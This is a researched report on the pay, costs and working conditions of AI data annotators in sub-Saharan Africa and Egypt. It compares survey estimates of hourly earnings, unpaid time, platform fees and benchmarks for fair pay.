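According to Toloka, a worker can make $100 a month from simple tasks. At $7 an hour, that would take only about 14 hours of accepted work a month. Thandiwe, another South African freelancer, said nobody could earn what the company promised without working 12 to 16 hours a day. If Thandiwe meant a sum like $100 a month, most people's real hourly pay must have been far below $7. The five accounts show that Toloka leaves some work unpaid, but not how often, so the 15% in the example is an assumption.

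Longer tasks also make pay less predictable. Suppose a reviewer rejects 15% of tasks at random. Someone who spends five hours on fifty short tasks will probably lose about 15% of the pay, while someone who spends the same time on one long task has a 15% chance of losing all of it. The average loss is the same, but the second worker can't rely on earning anything that day.

Freelancers on marketplaces can also lose pay when a contract is cancelled or they miss a deadline. For *Between a rock and a hard place*, Anwar and Graham (2021) interviewed 65 Upwork freelancers in five African countries in 2016 and 2017. Ozigbodi, an editor and proofreader in Ghana, spent well over 40 hours on a book for an agreed $400. Upwork then suspended the client's account over payment problems and cancelled the contract, and the client still owed her $200 when the researchers wrote up their study. Kenyangi, in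 Uganda, spent about ten hours writing film subtitles and completed three-quarters of them before the deadline passed. She received nothing, although the client had the subtitles she finished.

About a third of the workers in Fairwork's survey had at some point gone unpaid for a task they completed. This figure is the share of workers who had ever lost pay, so it can't be used as q, the share of work that clients refused. Someone who lost one payment in five years counts the same as someone who loses one every week.

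### Marketplace fees and paid bids

Upwork takes between 0% and 15% of a freelancer's earnings, depending on the contract. It shows the percentage before the freelancer sends a proposal or accepts an offer, and the percentage stays the same until the contract ends. A freelancer who wants to keep $7 an hour after a 10% fee has to charge $7.78. If the client gets a refund, Upwork returns its fee on that amount.

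Bidding also costs money. Freelancers pay for most proposals with tokens called Connects, which the randomised trial will give to some participants. Upwork's *About Connects* lists them at $0.15 each and warns that spending them doesn't guarantee that a client will look at a proposal. The number needed varies with the size of the job and the demand for it. Freelancers can spend extra Connects to move a proposal up the list, and an optional badge showing that Upwork has verified their identity costs 35 Connects, or $5.25.

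Freelancers don't need Connects to answer a client's invitation, but some new freelancers must buy Connects or a paid membership before they can send any proposal, even in reply to an invitation. Upwork collects its service fee only after the client pays, but it charges for Connects and memberships when freelancers buy them, so a beginner can lose money without ever getting a job (Upwork, 2026).

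Suppose each proposal costs 10 Connects and a newcomer wins one contract for every 20 proposals. She spends $30 on bids for each contract she wins. If the contract is worth $100 and Upwork takes 10%, she keeps $60. If each proposal takes her 15 minutes to write, she has also worked five unpaid hours before the job starts. The same $30 would be only 3% of a $1,000 contract, but most small annotation jobs pay far less than that.

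A newcomer may win fewer than one bid in 20. When Upwork introduced the charge, Entrepreneur reported that many projects were attracting between 50 and 100 proposals and that clients often sorted them by the freelancer's experience on the site. Clients had complained that they couldn't cope with the number. A charge discourages people from bidding on everything, which should improve the chances of those who do bid, but it is hardest on people who haven't yet earned anything.

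### Withdrawal and currency charges

Upwork's withdrawal fee takes a larger share of earnings from freelancers who earn little. Each transfer to a local bank costs $0.99, and some banks add their own fee, according to Upwork's *What are the fees, limits, and timing of Direct to Local Bank*. The $0.99 is almost 20% of a $5 withdrawal, the smallest Upwork allows, but about 1% of a $100 withdrawal. A freelancer can pay less in fees by making fewer, larger withdrawals, but she then has to wait for money she may need for food or mobile data.

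Kenyans can also use M-Pesa, the mobile money service, and usually receive the money within minutes. Upwork's *What are the fees and timing of Direct to Wallet payments?* explains that the withdrawal fee depends on the wallet and that the exchange rate already includes the cost of converting the currency. To find out how much she is paying for the conversion, a freelancer would have to compare the shillings she receives with what she would have received at that day's market rate.

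Freelancers who use the payment company Payoneer pay Upwork a transfer fee and may also pay Payoneer for account maintenance, currency conversion and ATM withdrawals. Freelancers with a US bank account used to withdraw to it for free. From 1 September 2026, each such withdrawal costs $2.99 if the freelancer's tax address is outside the United States, according to a notice quoted in The Sociable's *The Rising Cost of Freelancing* (2026).

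### Electricity, internet and equipment

Employees of an outsourcing firm often use its office, computers and internet connection. Freelancers have to arrange their own, which can be difficult where power cuts are frequent. The journalist Inès Marie Nga met one freelancer, a student she calls Boris, in Yaoundé, Cameroon. Her reporting appeared in Le Monde diplomatique's *KI-proletarene i Kamerun* (2026) and in Flamman's *Bakom AI-miraklet sitter Boris i mörkret*.

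Boris spends most evenings in an internet café because its old generator keeps the connection running when the rest of the district has no power. He outlines pedestrians, cars and road signs for Remotasks, which pays him a few cents per task. After four hours he may have earned 500 CFA francs, which is less than a dollar. He would lose money if the café charged more than 125 francs an hour.

Boris's case comes from one interview, so it can't represent Cameroonian annotators in general. But it does show why c, which was small in the example, matters more for workers on low task rates, who have little income to pay for a connection.

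Some of the freelancers in Anwar and Graham's study spent more on broadband than on food, hoping a better connection would bring more work. Others took out loans to buy computers, shared computers, or used public hotspots in cafés and libraries. Kufuo, a user-interface designer in Ghana, had lived on Coca-Cola and a loaf of bread several times, and said he would "rather pay for the internet and go hungry". He was earning twice what he had made in his previous job, so even relatively successful freelancers could run short of cash.

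Better-paid freelancers can pay to avoid these problems. Global Voices' *African women make economic gains through global gig economy* describes Vivian, an operations manager in Lagos who keeps working through power cuts with a 3.5 kWh battery system. Faith Abiodun Uwaifo, a virtual assistant, replaced a 3G hotspot with a 5G router because some clients reject freelancers with weak connections. In Accra, a finance specialist pays about $18.50 a day for a desk in a shared office. None of the three is an annotator, and an annotator on $3.40 an hour would have to work more than five hours to pay for that desk.

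A power cut also affects other parts of the formula. If it interrupts a timed task, the worker may not be paid for work already done. If it happens when a batch of tasks arrives, people elsewhere will claim them first, and the worker will spend more time searching for tasks.

### Long weeks and empty ones

Weeks of up to 60 hours were not uncommon among the freelancers Anwar and Graham interviewed, and Dayo, a Nigerian, sometimes worked about 80 hours at his busiest. In The Conversation, Anwar and Graham link the long hours to low pay per task, which led people to take on several contracts at once. Some platforms paid as little as $0.10 a task.

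The 80-hour figure is a peak rather than an average. The researchers chose people with varied experience, found some of them through other freelancers, and call their results indicative rather than representative. Twenty-eight of the 65 mainly did clerical work such as data entry and transcription, while the others included writers, marketers and accountants. The interviews took place several years before chatbots created most of today's annotation work.

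Time differences caused some of the long hours. Clients in the United States and Canada tended to post jobs late at night, African time, and even successful freelancers stayed up past midnight to look for them. In winter, a nine-to-five day in California runs from 8 pm to 4 am in Nairobi. Daniel, a Kenyan vet who had become a video editor, used to go to bed at three or four in the morning and developed migraines. *Working conditions, geography and gender in global crowdwork* (Berg and Rani, 2021) also concludes that time zones push online workers in poorer countries into antisocial hours.

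Freelancers with regular clients can sometimes avoid the worst of this. Uwaifo, whose clients mostly keep Pacific time, works from 3 pm to 9 pm in Nigeria. Annotators who have to claim tasks as soon as a platform releases them have less choice. An Outlier worker in Portugal told AlgorithmWatch that emails announcing new tasks arrived at around one in the morning, and that the tasks were all gone by the time the worker woke up.

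Working from home did not always make it easier to combine a job with raising children. Timmy, a South African mother in Anwar and Graham's study, got her children ready for school while exhausted from the previous night's work, then cleaned the house and worked from 2 pm until 10 pm. Other workers described back pain, poor sleep and loneliness.

Kanyugi told Rojas that labellers develop eye and back problems, anxiety and depression from "working 20 hours a day or six days a week". The 20-hour days must have come in short bursts, since nobody could keep them up for long. Kanyugi has done the work himself since 2018, but as vice-president of the Data Labelers Association he has reason to draw attention to the worst cases.

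Other workers have too little to do. In a note on very small online tasks, the World Bank found that people typically spent less than 10 hours a week on them and earned less than a quarter of their monthly income from them. John was paid for 36 hours over three months, an average of less than three a week. So little work may be enough for someone with another job, but it can't support a household.

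Long weeks and too little paid work can also occur together. If the freelancer in the example watched her dashboard for 30 hours instead of 10, she would have a 50-hour week with still only 20 paid hours, and her effective pay would fall to $2.04 an hour. Whether waiting counts as work is partly a matter of judgement. Refreshing a page because tasks disappear in seconds is clearly work, but cooking dinner with a phone nearby is harder to classify. Researchers who count that kind of waiting will report longer weeks and lower hourly pay than those who don't.

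### Freedom, flexibility, precarity and vulnerability

Freelancers in Anwar and Graham's study often valued the work and suffered from it at the same time. Anwar and Graham describe this with four terms, which they treat as parts of a continuum. Freedom, in their sense, includes access to paid work and income that people couldn't find locally, and the self-respect that comes with it. Flexibility is control over when and where to work. Precarity is insecurity, which they trace to temporary contracts and an oversupply of workers. Vulnerability means having no acceptable alternative to bad treatment, and they connect it with rating systems and surveillance that push people to work harder, harming their health.

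Individual cases show the difference between precarity and vulnerability. Pat, in South Africa, experienced precarity when a long-term customer service contract with a French client ended overnight. Some data-entry workers were vulnerable even while their contracts continued. They earned $1 or $2 an hour but felt unable to refuse those terms or ask for more because they thought the client would replace them.

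The same features of the work can benefit one freelancer and harm another. People with degrees, high ratings and long work histories could often choose their hours and negotiate. Ben, a virtual assistant in Kenya, cancelled his contract twice when a Canadian client refused him a raise. The client hired him back at a higher rate each time, but he gained only half a dollar an hour in total. Newcomers and people with no other income had to take what they could get. Felix similarly told Arends that most of the Toloka workers he knew felt they had to keep going because their families depended on them.

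Anwar and Graham accept that freelancers may be less insecure online than in local jobs, and most of their interviewees said the platform paid better. Abaeze, a Nigerian graduate, made roughly $500 a month, about as much as some large companies paid new graduates. The researchers still consider the work insecure in absolute terms, because clients can end contracts at will and none of the 65 interviewees got health insurance or a pension from a client.

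The researchers' argument is weaker where they discount what workers told them. When Karl, in Nigeria, called platforms a "marketplace of benefits", they suggested that this could be "false consciousness", meaning that he had adopted a view that served the companies' interests rather than his own. But he may have compared Upwork with the jobs he could get in Abuja and preferred Upwork. Interviews can't settle which explanation is right. Their central observation, that control over one's hours depends on having enough work to turn some down, doesn't rely on either explanation.

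### Violent and sexual material

Some annotators have to look closely at material that most people would avoid. In March 2026, 404 Media's *'AI Is African Intelligence'* reported that Michael Geoffrey Asia, a Kenyan, spent eight hours a day labelling what was happening in each frame of pornographic videos for a data-labelling company. After that he started a second job, exchanging sexual messages with strangers under invented identities. He developed insomnia, post-traumatic stress disorder and sexual difficulties, and eventually stopped. He is now secretary general of the Data Labelers Association.

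*The Emotional Labor Behind AI Intimacy* (Asia, 2025) describes the second job, in which Asia ran three to five personas at a time and often took over conversations that other people had begun. Each message paid $0.05 and had to reach a minimum length. The company required him to type at least 40 words a minute. At that speed, even if he never stopped typing and kept each message to 20 words, he could have sent only 120 an hour, for $6. He also had to read the earlier conversation, so he must have earned considerably less.

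Asia couldn't refuse or skip a conversation, however uncomfortable it made him. He worked at night in a single room in Mathare, a poor district of Nairobi, while his wife and children slept beside him. Because he had signed a non-disclosure agreement, he told his wife he was fixing computer problems. One of the seven colleagues he interviewed for his account said he had lost his relationship and contact with his two-year-old son because of the job.

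He suspected that the company was using the conversations to train AI companions, or that users believed they were already talking to one. The company never confirmed either. If he was wrong, the chat work wasn't data annotation, although he got into it through colleagues at Sama while working as a labeller.

Asia's case is also hard to assign to a single route, because he worked for the outsourcing firm Sama and several other companies, including Appen, and 404 Media's article doesn't identify which company gave him the pornography. Since he did both jobs during the same period, nobody can tell how much of the harm each caused. His testimony is strong evidence that such work can harm a person, but it doesn't show how many freelancers do it.

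Kanyugi, who has outlined wounds in crime-scene photographs, told Rojas that nobody offered him mental health support. People suing Scale AI in the United States say the work required them to talk to a chatbot about subjects such as suicide, poisoning and murder. Developers commission these conversations to learn how a model responds to dangerous requests, so demand may continue even as models take over simpler labelling.

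Scale AI declined to discuss the lawsuits but acknowledged to Rojas that some of its work includes sensitive content. It said it always warns workers in advance, lets them stop a task at any time, and offers mental health resources and an anonymous support line. Rojas doesn't name the company that gave Kanyugi the crime-scene images, so Scale AI's reply doesn't necessarily contradict his account.

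A right to stop working on disturbing material is less useful if workers lose pay when they use it. Outlier workers told AlgorithmWatch that they stopped earning when they abandoned a task because they had run out of time. If the same rule applies to disturbing tasks, someone who gives up on one after 40 minutes isn't paid for that time. A worker who often opts out may also worry about getting fewer tasks later. Paying workers for the time already spent would remove at least the immediate penalty.

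There is much more evidence on content moderators at outsourcing firms than on freelancers. Moderators for Meta in several countries, including Kenya and Ghana, have brought legal action over working conditions and alleged psychological harm. They generally had an employer, a workplace and colleagues who had seen the same material, which made it easier to compare experiences and organise. Their rates of illness can't simply be applied to freelancers, who may see disturbing images only occasionally or, like Asia, for eight hours a day. Freelancers working at home may also have nobody nearby they are allowed to tell about what they see.

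Some workers objected less to the material than to how their work might be used. Arends told the five Toloka freelancers about a 2023 investigation by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which reported that Toloka was helping to develop facial recognition software that the Russian government used to find and arrest protesters. Toloka disputes this, saying it does no business in Russia and has no Russian clients. None of the five had known what their tasks were for, and some were shocked that they might have contributed to such a system.

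## What annotators in sub-Saharan Africa earn

The most recent survey of annotators' pay in sub-Saharan Africa covers 57 people in Kenya, who earned an average of roughly $170 to $200 in a month. That is above Kenya's minimum wage and comes to about a dollar an hour for someone working full time. Other estimates range from about 20 cents an hour, for one student in Cameroon, to $1.33, the African average in a worldwide survey from 2017. All are well below the $8 an hour RWS advertises for Swahili work in Kenya, partly because of unpaid time and partly because the surveys cover simpler tasks.

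### Kenya in 2026

WageIndicator, a foundation that publishes wage data, carried out the Kenyan survey with the Data Labelers Association and released preliminary results in June 2026. Women reported earning an average of KSh 21,850 in the previous month from their main platform or outsourcing firm, and men reported an average of KSh 26,107.

These averages combine freelancers with employees of outsourcing firms. The preliminary results don't break down pay by group or contract type, so they don't show what Kenyan freelancers earn. According to WageIndicator's *Pay survey for data workers in Kenya*, an online dashboard and a full research report will follow, which could provide the breakdown. The only detail about contracts is the association's statement that CloudFactory, an outsourcing firm, now offers three- and six-month contracts on new projects.

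The survey also asks about only one main source of income. This would normally capture an employee's whole monthly wage, but it would leave out what a freelancer earned on any other platforms. The survey could therefore understate freelancers' total income. It could also overstate how much of their main platform's pay they keep, because they have to cover their own internet and electricity costs.

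After adjusting for hours, WageIndicator found that 94% of the women and 72% of the men earned at least the minimum wage for similar jobs. Kenya's minimum for general labourers in the largest cities rose by 12% on 1 May 2026, to KSh 18,047 a month, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). Before that it was about KSh 16,114. The average woman in the survey earned 21% more than the new minimum and the average man 45% more. The minimum wage doesn't cover freelancers, so for them it is only a point of comparison.

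Far fewer respondents reached the Living Tariff, WageIndicator's estimate of the hourly rate self-employed people need to charge to live decently. It is meant to cover more than a living wage, which is the pay an employee needs for a decent basic standard of living. WageIndicator's *Living Wages in the Gig Economy* (2024) explains that self-employed people pay all their own social security and work costs, and need time for activities that earn nothing. Only two in ten men in the Kenyan survey reached the Living Tariff, and none of the women did.

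Respondents with several platforms worked significantly more than 45 hours a week. Some men reported 229 paid hours in the month, about 53 a week. Women averaged 20 unpaid hours a month, and 28% of men had spent unpaid time on clients, administration or training. If a woman on the average income worked 45 paid hours a week, the unpaid hours would lower her hourly pay from KSh 112 to KSh 102, or from about 86 cents to 78.

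Some rates are much lower than the averages. Kanyugi told WageIndicator about a worker who had three jobs and earned less than $300 a month in total. He had also just seen a platform offering $0.30 for 1,000 tasks. Someone who spent only three seconds on each task would earn 36 cents an hour.

#### The effect of Meta's withdrawal

More than 1,000 workers in Kenya lost their jobs when Meta ended its contract with Sama, and WageIndicator ran the survey at the peak of the layoffs. Some respondents may have reported their last wage from a job they no longer had. Others may have reported low earnings from their first month on a new platform. People who still had work may not have answered for fear of losing it, although the survey was anonymous.

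It is impossible to say whether these effects raised or lowered the averages. They probably made the sample less typical of freelancers, since an event at an outsourcing firm had just given that firm's workers a strong reason to take part. The small sample adds to the uncertainty. If about half the respondents were men, the two in ten men who earned the Living Tariff were five or six people.

### What the World Bank calculated

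Microwork is the World Bank's term for small online tasks that take seconds or minutes, such as tagging images or transcribing short clips. The bank's *Can Poor, Vulnerable, and Low-Skilled Workers Also Access Digital Jobs?* concludes that microworkers in low- and lower-middle-income countries could earn more than their country's minimum wage. The researchers calculated this from the pay per task and didn't measure what anyone earned in an hour.

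The researchers first copied the public profiles of more than 4,200 workers from one of the largest microwork platforms. From the workers' total earnings and number of completed tasks, they calculated an average of less than $0.15 per task worldwide. They divided each country's minimum wage by this average to find how many tasks a worker would need to complete in an hour to earn the minimum wage. Because more than 90% of tasks took about ten minutes or less, they judged that workers in poorer countries could complete enough tasks to do so.

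Whether an annotator in Kenya earns more than the minimum wage can depend on a steady supply of tasks. The current minimum of KSh 18,047 a month comes to about 71 cents an hour for a 45-hour week. An annotator who completed six ten-minute tasks an hour at 15 cents each would earn 90 cents. But if she spent 27% of her time looking for tasks and taking unpaid tests, she would have only 44 minutes of each hour for paid work and would earn about 66 cents, which is less than the minimum.

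Fifteen cents a task is also a generous assumption for a poor country, since average pay per task in the United States was at least three times that in Bangladesh. At ten cents a task, the Kenyan would need to finish more than seven tasks an hour to reach the minimum wage, even with no time lost between them. Shorter tasks would make this easier, but the researchers don't report how long a task typically takes.

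The World Bank notes that sub-Saharan Africa was under-represented on the platform it studied. It also notes that the legal minimum wage can be a poor guide to local wages, because many employers ignore it and starting pay in some countries is higher. Its conclusion is best read as applying to hourly pay when work is available, because few microworkers work enough hours to earn the equivalent of a full-time minimum wage.

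### Unpaid work in seven African countries

Surveys that recruit through a platform miss people who tried the work and gave up. *What is the state of microwork in Africa?* (Mothobi, Schoentgen and Gillwald, 2018) avoids this problem by using nationally representative surveys from Ghana, Kenya, Mozambique, Nigeria, Rwanda, South Africa and Tanzania. Research ICT Africa conducted the surveys in 2017 to study access to phones and the internet.

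Of the 9,163 respondents, only 139 had done work they found through online platforms. About 30% of those said they had sometimes taken part without ever being paid, similar to the third of online freelancers who told Fairwork in 2022 that they had gone unpaid for a completed task.

Only 26% of the 139, however, or about 36 people across seven countries, did work resembling data annotation, such as online surveys and data entry. Mothobi and colleagues counted any job arranged online as microwork, so 22% of the group cleaned homes or did laundry, 10% shopped for other people and 5% drove for companies such as Uber. The researchers don't report non-payment separately for the people who did online tasks.

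The surveys also lacked data on income from the work, so they can't show how much money people lost. But the money seems to have mattered, since only 15% of the 139 said they could live comfortably without it.

### Worldwide averages from 2017 and 2023

The most widely cited regional figures come from the ILO report *Digital Labour Platforms and the Future of Work* (Berg, 2018). They are based on a 2017 survey of workers on five microtask platforms, including Amazon Mechanical Turk and Clickworker. Counting both paid and unpaid time, workers averaged $1.33 an hour in Africa, $2.22 in Asia and the Pacific, $3.00 in Europe and Central Asia, and $4.70 in Northern America.

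Some of this gap arose because people in different regions used different platforms. About 86% of respondents on Prolific, which had a policy of fair pay, lived in the United States or the United Kingdom. But pay differed even on the same platform. Americans on Mechanical Turk averaged about 2.5 times as much per hour as Indians. The difference grew to 4.6 times when the researchers compared people with similar characteristics doing similar tasks, because the Indians were on average better educated and more experienced.

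In the ILO's figures, counting unpaid time lowers average earnings worldwide by about a quarter, from $4.43 to $3.31 an hour. The World Economic Forum's *Digital Labour Platforms Impact Working Conditions. Here's How* (2020) puts unpaid work at "20 minutes every hour". This matches the ILO's pay figures only if the 20 minutes are added to each paid hour, so that a worker works 80 minutes to be paid for 60. The same article reports that 88% of respondents wanted more of this work, an average of 12 extra hours a week.

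Fairwork (2023) found that 250 workers in 51 countries earned an average of $2.15 an hour, including unpaid time, on platforms such as Appen, Clickworker and Remotasks. They spent an average of 23.5 hours a week on the platforms, 6.3 of them unpaid, and earned $50.30, or $2.92 per paid hour. Fairwork sampled workers fairly evenly across continents but gives no separate average for African workers, so the overall average is a poor guide to what annotators in Lagos or Nairobi earned.

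### Egypt and Cameroon

Egypt lies outside sub-Saharan Africa, but its data workers use many of the same platforms. *Data Work in Egypt* reports a survey of people on two of them, Microworkers and Clickworker, run between May and September 2024. The survey received 639 complete responses. The average worker earned $58.76 a month, or $1.22 an hour, and spent 12.3 hours a week on the platforms.

The study compares its hourly figure with $4.43, which it calls the ILO's average for developing countries. That figure was actually the worldwide average and excluded unpaid time, so the comparison makes Egyptian pay look far worse than it was. The ILO's African average of $1.33 is a closer comparison. Measured against it, pay in dollars seems to have changed little, although the two samples differ too much to measure a trend.

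The lowest figure comes from Flamman's November 2026 report on Boris, the student in Cameroon, who earned 500 CFA francs for four hours, or about 21 cents an hour. This is one person's rough estimate and doesn't separate time spent labelling from time spent waiting, but it shows that someone can still earn far less than the Kenyan average from ordinary image labelling.

### The measurements compared

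| Source | Year of data | Sample | How researchers found workers | Kind of work | Counts unpaid time? | Result | Minimum wage at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WageIndicator | 2026 | 57 in Kenya | Through the Data Labelers Association | Data work for platforms and outsourcing firms | Reported separately | KSh 21,850 a month for women, KSh 26,107 for men | KSh 16,114 a month; KSh 18,047 from 1 May |
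| Flamman | 2026 | One student in Cameroon | Journalist's interview | Image labelling | Unclear | About $0.21 an hour | Not given |
| *Data Work in Egypt* | 2024 | 639 in Egypt | Paid tasks on two platforms | Microtasks | Unclear | $1.22 an hour; $58.76 a month | About $147 a month, as the study gives it |
| World Bank | Published 2024 | Over 4,200 profiles worldwide | Copied from one platform | Microtasks | No | "Could earn" more than the minimum in poorer countries | Each country's own |
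| Fairwork | 2023 | 250 in 51 countries | Mostly through the platforms | Microtasks | Yes | $2.15 an hour | Varies by country |
| Berg | 2017 | 2,029 worldwide | Users of five platforms | Microtasks | Yes | $1.33 an hour in Africa, $4.70 in Northern America | Varies by country; $7.25 an hour in the US |
| Mothobi and colleagues | 2017 | 139 in seven African countries | National surveys | Online tasks, cleaning, shopping, driving | No pay data | About 30% had sometimes gone unpaid | Not applicable |

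### Why the results differ

#### Hours and months

Kenyan respondents earned about three times as much a month as Egyptian ones, mainly because they seem to have worked much longer hours. WageIndicator hasn't published average hours, but if the Kenyans averaged 45 paid hours a week, the women earned about $0.86 an hour and the men about $1.03, both less than the Egyptians' $1.22.

Low monthly earnings can therefore result from low rates or little work, while high earnings can result from working every evening and weekend. Pay also varies greatly from month to month. The Egyptian researchers grouped workers by how much their earnings had varied over three months, and the group with the most extreme swings was the largest. A survey that asks only about the previous month will include some people who had an unusually good month and others who earned almost nothing.

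#### Averages and medians

Respondents in Egypt had earned an average of $58.76 in the previous month. Nearly half had earned less than $30, so the typical worker made only a little over half the average. About 4% had earned more than $300, and a few high earners can pull an average well above what most people make.

The median was also below the average in the ILO survey. Workers worldwide earned an average of $3.31 an hour, but half earned less than $2.16. If earnings in Africa were distributed similarly, an average of $1.33 would correspond to a median of around 87 cents.

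Researchers also calculate averages in different ways. If one person earns $20 in five hours and another earns $40 in 40 hours, their hourly rates are $4 and $1, which average $2.50. Dividing their combined $60 by their combined 45 hours gives $1.33. Fairwork used the second method, which gives more weight to people who work long hours, while Berg averaged individual workers' hourly rates. Fairwork's $2.15 and the ILO's $3.31 would therefore probably differ even if the two had surveyed the same people.

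#### Who answered

Nearly all the pay data come from people who were still working. Fairwork required at least a month's experience on a platform, which excluded anyone who had passed the tests but never received a task. The World Bank could copy only the profiles that the platform's software displayed, so it tried different sorting orders to reduce the risk of seeing mainly the most successful workers. Average pay across everyone the platforms had admitted would be lower.

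Recruiting through platforms also favours people who are online looking for small tasks. The Egyptian questionnaire was itself a paid task, so workers busy with better-paid projects had less reason to take it. A survey run through a workers' association may instead over-represent people with grievances, as well as people who are more experienced and depend more on data work. The Kenyan sample seems to include many such people, since some worked over 50 hours a week.

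Neither method reaches all annotators. Workers on borrowed accounts have good reason to avoid a survey that appears on the platform, and those who get tasks through friends may never hear of the association. The national surveys by Mothobi and colleagues could have included both groups, but they would have needed a far larger sample to support any conclusions about annotators.

#### Exchange rates

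Platforms usually pay in dollars, so a worker's local income can change even when the rate doesn't. A dollar bought about 103 Kenyan shillings in 2017 and about 130 in 2026. The ILO's $1.33 an hour was worth KSh 137 in 2017 and would be worth KSh 173 now. Kenyan prices have risen by more than the dollar has over that period, so someone still earning $1.33 an hour would receive more shillings but be able to buy less with them.

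The official exchange rate may also differ from the one workers get. In Egypt, 120 respondents had used unofficial intermediaries in the United Arab Emirates to transfer their earnings. One worker said Clickworker held payments for 39 days before sending them to PayPal, and that the money then didn't reach a card until the start of the next month. A worker paid in dollars gets more local currency if it falls during such a delay and less if it rises. Fees also reduce the amount.

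### Women's and men's pay

Women in the Kenyan survey earned 16% less a month than men, but men's longer hours could explain most of the difference. If both were paid the same hourly rate, men would have to work 19% longer than women to produce the whole gap. The men who reported 229 paid hours a month worked 17% longer than someone with a 45-hour week. WageIndicator says that a few men raised the male average by working very long hours.

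Adjusted for hours, men's pay was also more likely than women's to be below the minimum wage. Many of the men who earned more each month may therefore have had lower hourly pay. But Kinyua, the association's president, described seeing "a huge difference" between what women and men earned for high-quality work. The published averages can't confirm or rule this out, because they don't compare people doing the same tasks.

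In Egypt, women earned about 9% less than men and spent about 9% less time on the platforms each week, so their hourly pay was almost the same. But 51% of women checked for new tasks more than once a day, compared with 38% of men. If they didn't count those checks as working time, their effective hourly pay was lower than it appears.

In the ILO's 2017 survey, women earned more than men on Microworkers, about the same on Clickworker, and 5% to 18% less on the other platforms. Once the researchers accounted for differences in education, experience and other characteristics, most of the gaps were no longer statistically significant.

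The World Bank found no effect of gender on microworkers' earnings, but it measured those earnings indirectly because it expected people to understate them. It asked what monthly salary would persuade them to give up microwork for a full-time job, and assumed that the answer was proportional to their current income. A mother who needs to work from home might ask for a high salary however little she earns online, which would hide a pay gap. The analysis also covered only India and Bangladesh.

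The gender pay gap may also depend on who sets the price. On microtask platforms, the client usually offers the same amount to anyone eligible for the task. Freelancers on a marketplace set their own rates, and the World Bank reports that women on some marketplaces quoted lower hourly rates than men. An African woman might therefore face a larger pay gap on a marketplace such as Upwork than on an annotation platform, though none of these studies tested that in Africa.

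### Generalists and experts

The surveys don't show how much more African specialists earn than people doing basic labelling. Advertised rates suggest a large difference, but they don't show how much paid work those specialists get.

World Bank researchers knew each worker's total earnings and how many tasks of each type the person had done, so they estimated the prices that would best explain the totals. By their estimate, data annotation and data collection were among the lower-paid tasks, while writing articles and translating paid more. People who had completed more tasks earned no more per task than newcomers, although they had slightly better ratings. The researchers also found that education made no difference to earnings, but they had to infer earnings indirectly, as they did for gender.

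If this also holds for annotation platforms, a degree raises a worker's pay only when it leads to better-paid projects. A Kenyan doctor drawing boxes around cars would get the same amount as anyone else on the task. Most of the Kenyan respondents had a bachelor's degree and still earned close to the minimum wage. Some online work in Africa paid well in 2017, but Mothobi and colleagues found only very small numbers of highly skilled freelancers doing it, mostly in South Africa.

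### Comparison with other local jobs

Kenya's data workers earn more than the minimum wage but less than most people in formal jobs. According to official figures reported by allAfrica, the largest group of earners in 2025, about 1.5 million people, made between KSh 50,000 and KSh 99,999 a month. Another 1.1 million earned between KSh 30,000 and KSh 49,999. Men in the WageIndicator survey earned less than KSh 30,000 a month on average, and women earned even less.

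These official figures must leave out most informal workers, because they show only 11,884 people earning less than KSh 10,000 a month in a country of more than 50 million. They are a useful comparison for a graduate choosing between data work and teaching, but much too high a standard for someone whose alternative is selling goods by the roadside.

Data entry is closer to annotation. Payscale's *Average Data Entry Specialist Hourly Pay in Kenya* (2026) gives an average of KSh 200 an hour, with a quarter of workers earning KSh 103 or less. If respondents to the Kenyan survey worked 45 hours a week, the average woman made KSh 112 an hour and the average man KSh 134, which would put both in the lower half of data-entry workers. However, Payscale is a commercial site, and its average and median are the same round number, which suggests that few people reported their pay.

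Comparing wages also leaves out costs and benefits. An employee on KSh 25,000 keeps more of it than a freelancer with the same income, who has to pay for her own work expenses and insurance. But the freelancer saves the time and cost of commuting, and may be able to fit the work around another job.

Nearly half the Egyptian respondents had another job besides platform work, and almost two-thirds of those jobs were full-time. Respondents earned $1.22 an hour online, slightly more than the average Egyptian hourly wage of $1.01, but their monthly earnings from platforms were less than half the minimum wage. The hourly rate is reasonable for extra work, but the monthly income falls far short of a living. Still, three-quarters of respondents said they needed it to pay their bills.

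Around 60% of African workers in the ILO survey who had another job sometimes did online tasks while at that job. A security guard who labels images during a quiet night shift gives up little by doing so, and may find a rate below the minimum wage worth accepting. Someone who has to rent a computer for the same task could lose money at that rate.

Where jobs are scarce, the alternative to annotation may be no paid work. Flamman reports that 61.4% of Cameroon's labour force was unemployed or underemployed in 2021, and that a young person's monthly income rarely exceeds 50,000 CFA francs, or about $85. This helps explain why Boris keeps going back to the café. But at 125 francs an hour, he would have to work 400 hours a month to earn 50,000 francs, or more than 13 hours every day.

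## The dispute over what counts as fair pay

People who argue about annotators' pay often accept the same figures but compare them with different benchmarks. The common ones are the market rate a worker will accept, the local minimum wage, a local living wage, and what someone in a rich country gets for the same task. The pay of a Kenyan annotator on an average income meets the market rate. It may or may not meet the minimum wage, depending on which minimum applies, and it is far below both a living wage and rich-country pay.

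### Four benchmarks

Platforms mostly defend the market rate. On this view, pay is fair if the worker knew the terms and took the job anyway, since she must have preferred it to her other options. Toloka, for example, points out that workers see the fee before they begin and can stop at any time. But people with worse options accept less, so by this standard a rate that nobody would have taken last year can become fair when an economy collapses. Julián Posada, a Yale researcher who studied Venezuelan data workers during their country's collapse, argues that platforms profit from this (Hendrix, 2026, *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them*).

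Scale AI and Appen promise to pay at least the local minimum wage. Governments publish this figure, which makes the promise easier to check. But minimum wages are designed for employees who work steady hours and use equipment their employer provides.

A living wage is based on what a household needs. Partnership on AI, an industry-funded non-profit, advises companies to pay annotators "at least the living wage for their location". Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2024) cite this advice with approval in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*. WageIndicator's Living Tariff is the equivalent of a living wage for self-employed people.

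Supporters of equal pay object to any adjustment for location. ITWeb, a South African technology site, complains that a task paying $50 an hour in the United States can pay a few dollars in Nairobi, and calls the difference deliberate. Graham, Lehdonvirta and colleagues make a milder argument in *The Risks and Rewards of Online Gig Work At the Global Margins* (2017). They ask why an American employer who hires a Kenyan should be able to avoid both countries' labour laws. If American law applied, the Kenyan would get at least the federal minimum of $7.25 an hour, though not necessarily as much as an American colleague.

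### One annotator in Nairobi

A woman in Nairobi might earn KSh 21,850 a month from annotation, the average for women in WageIndicator's 2026 survey. If she does 45 paid hours a week, the usual Kenyan working week according to WageIndicator's *Minimum Wage* (2026), she makes KSh 112 an hour, or about 86 cents.

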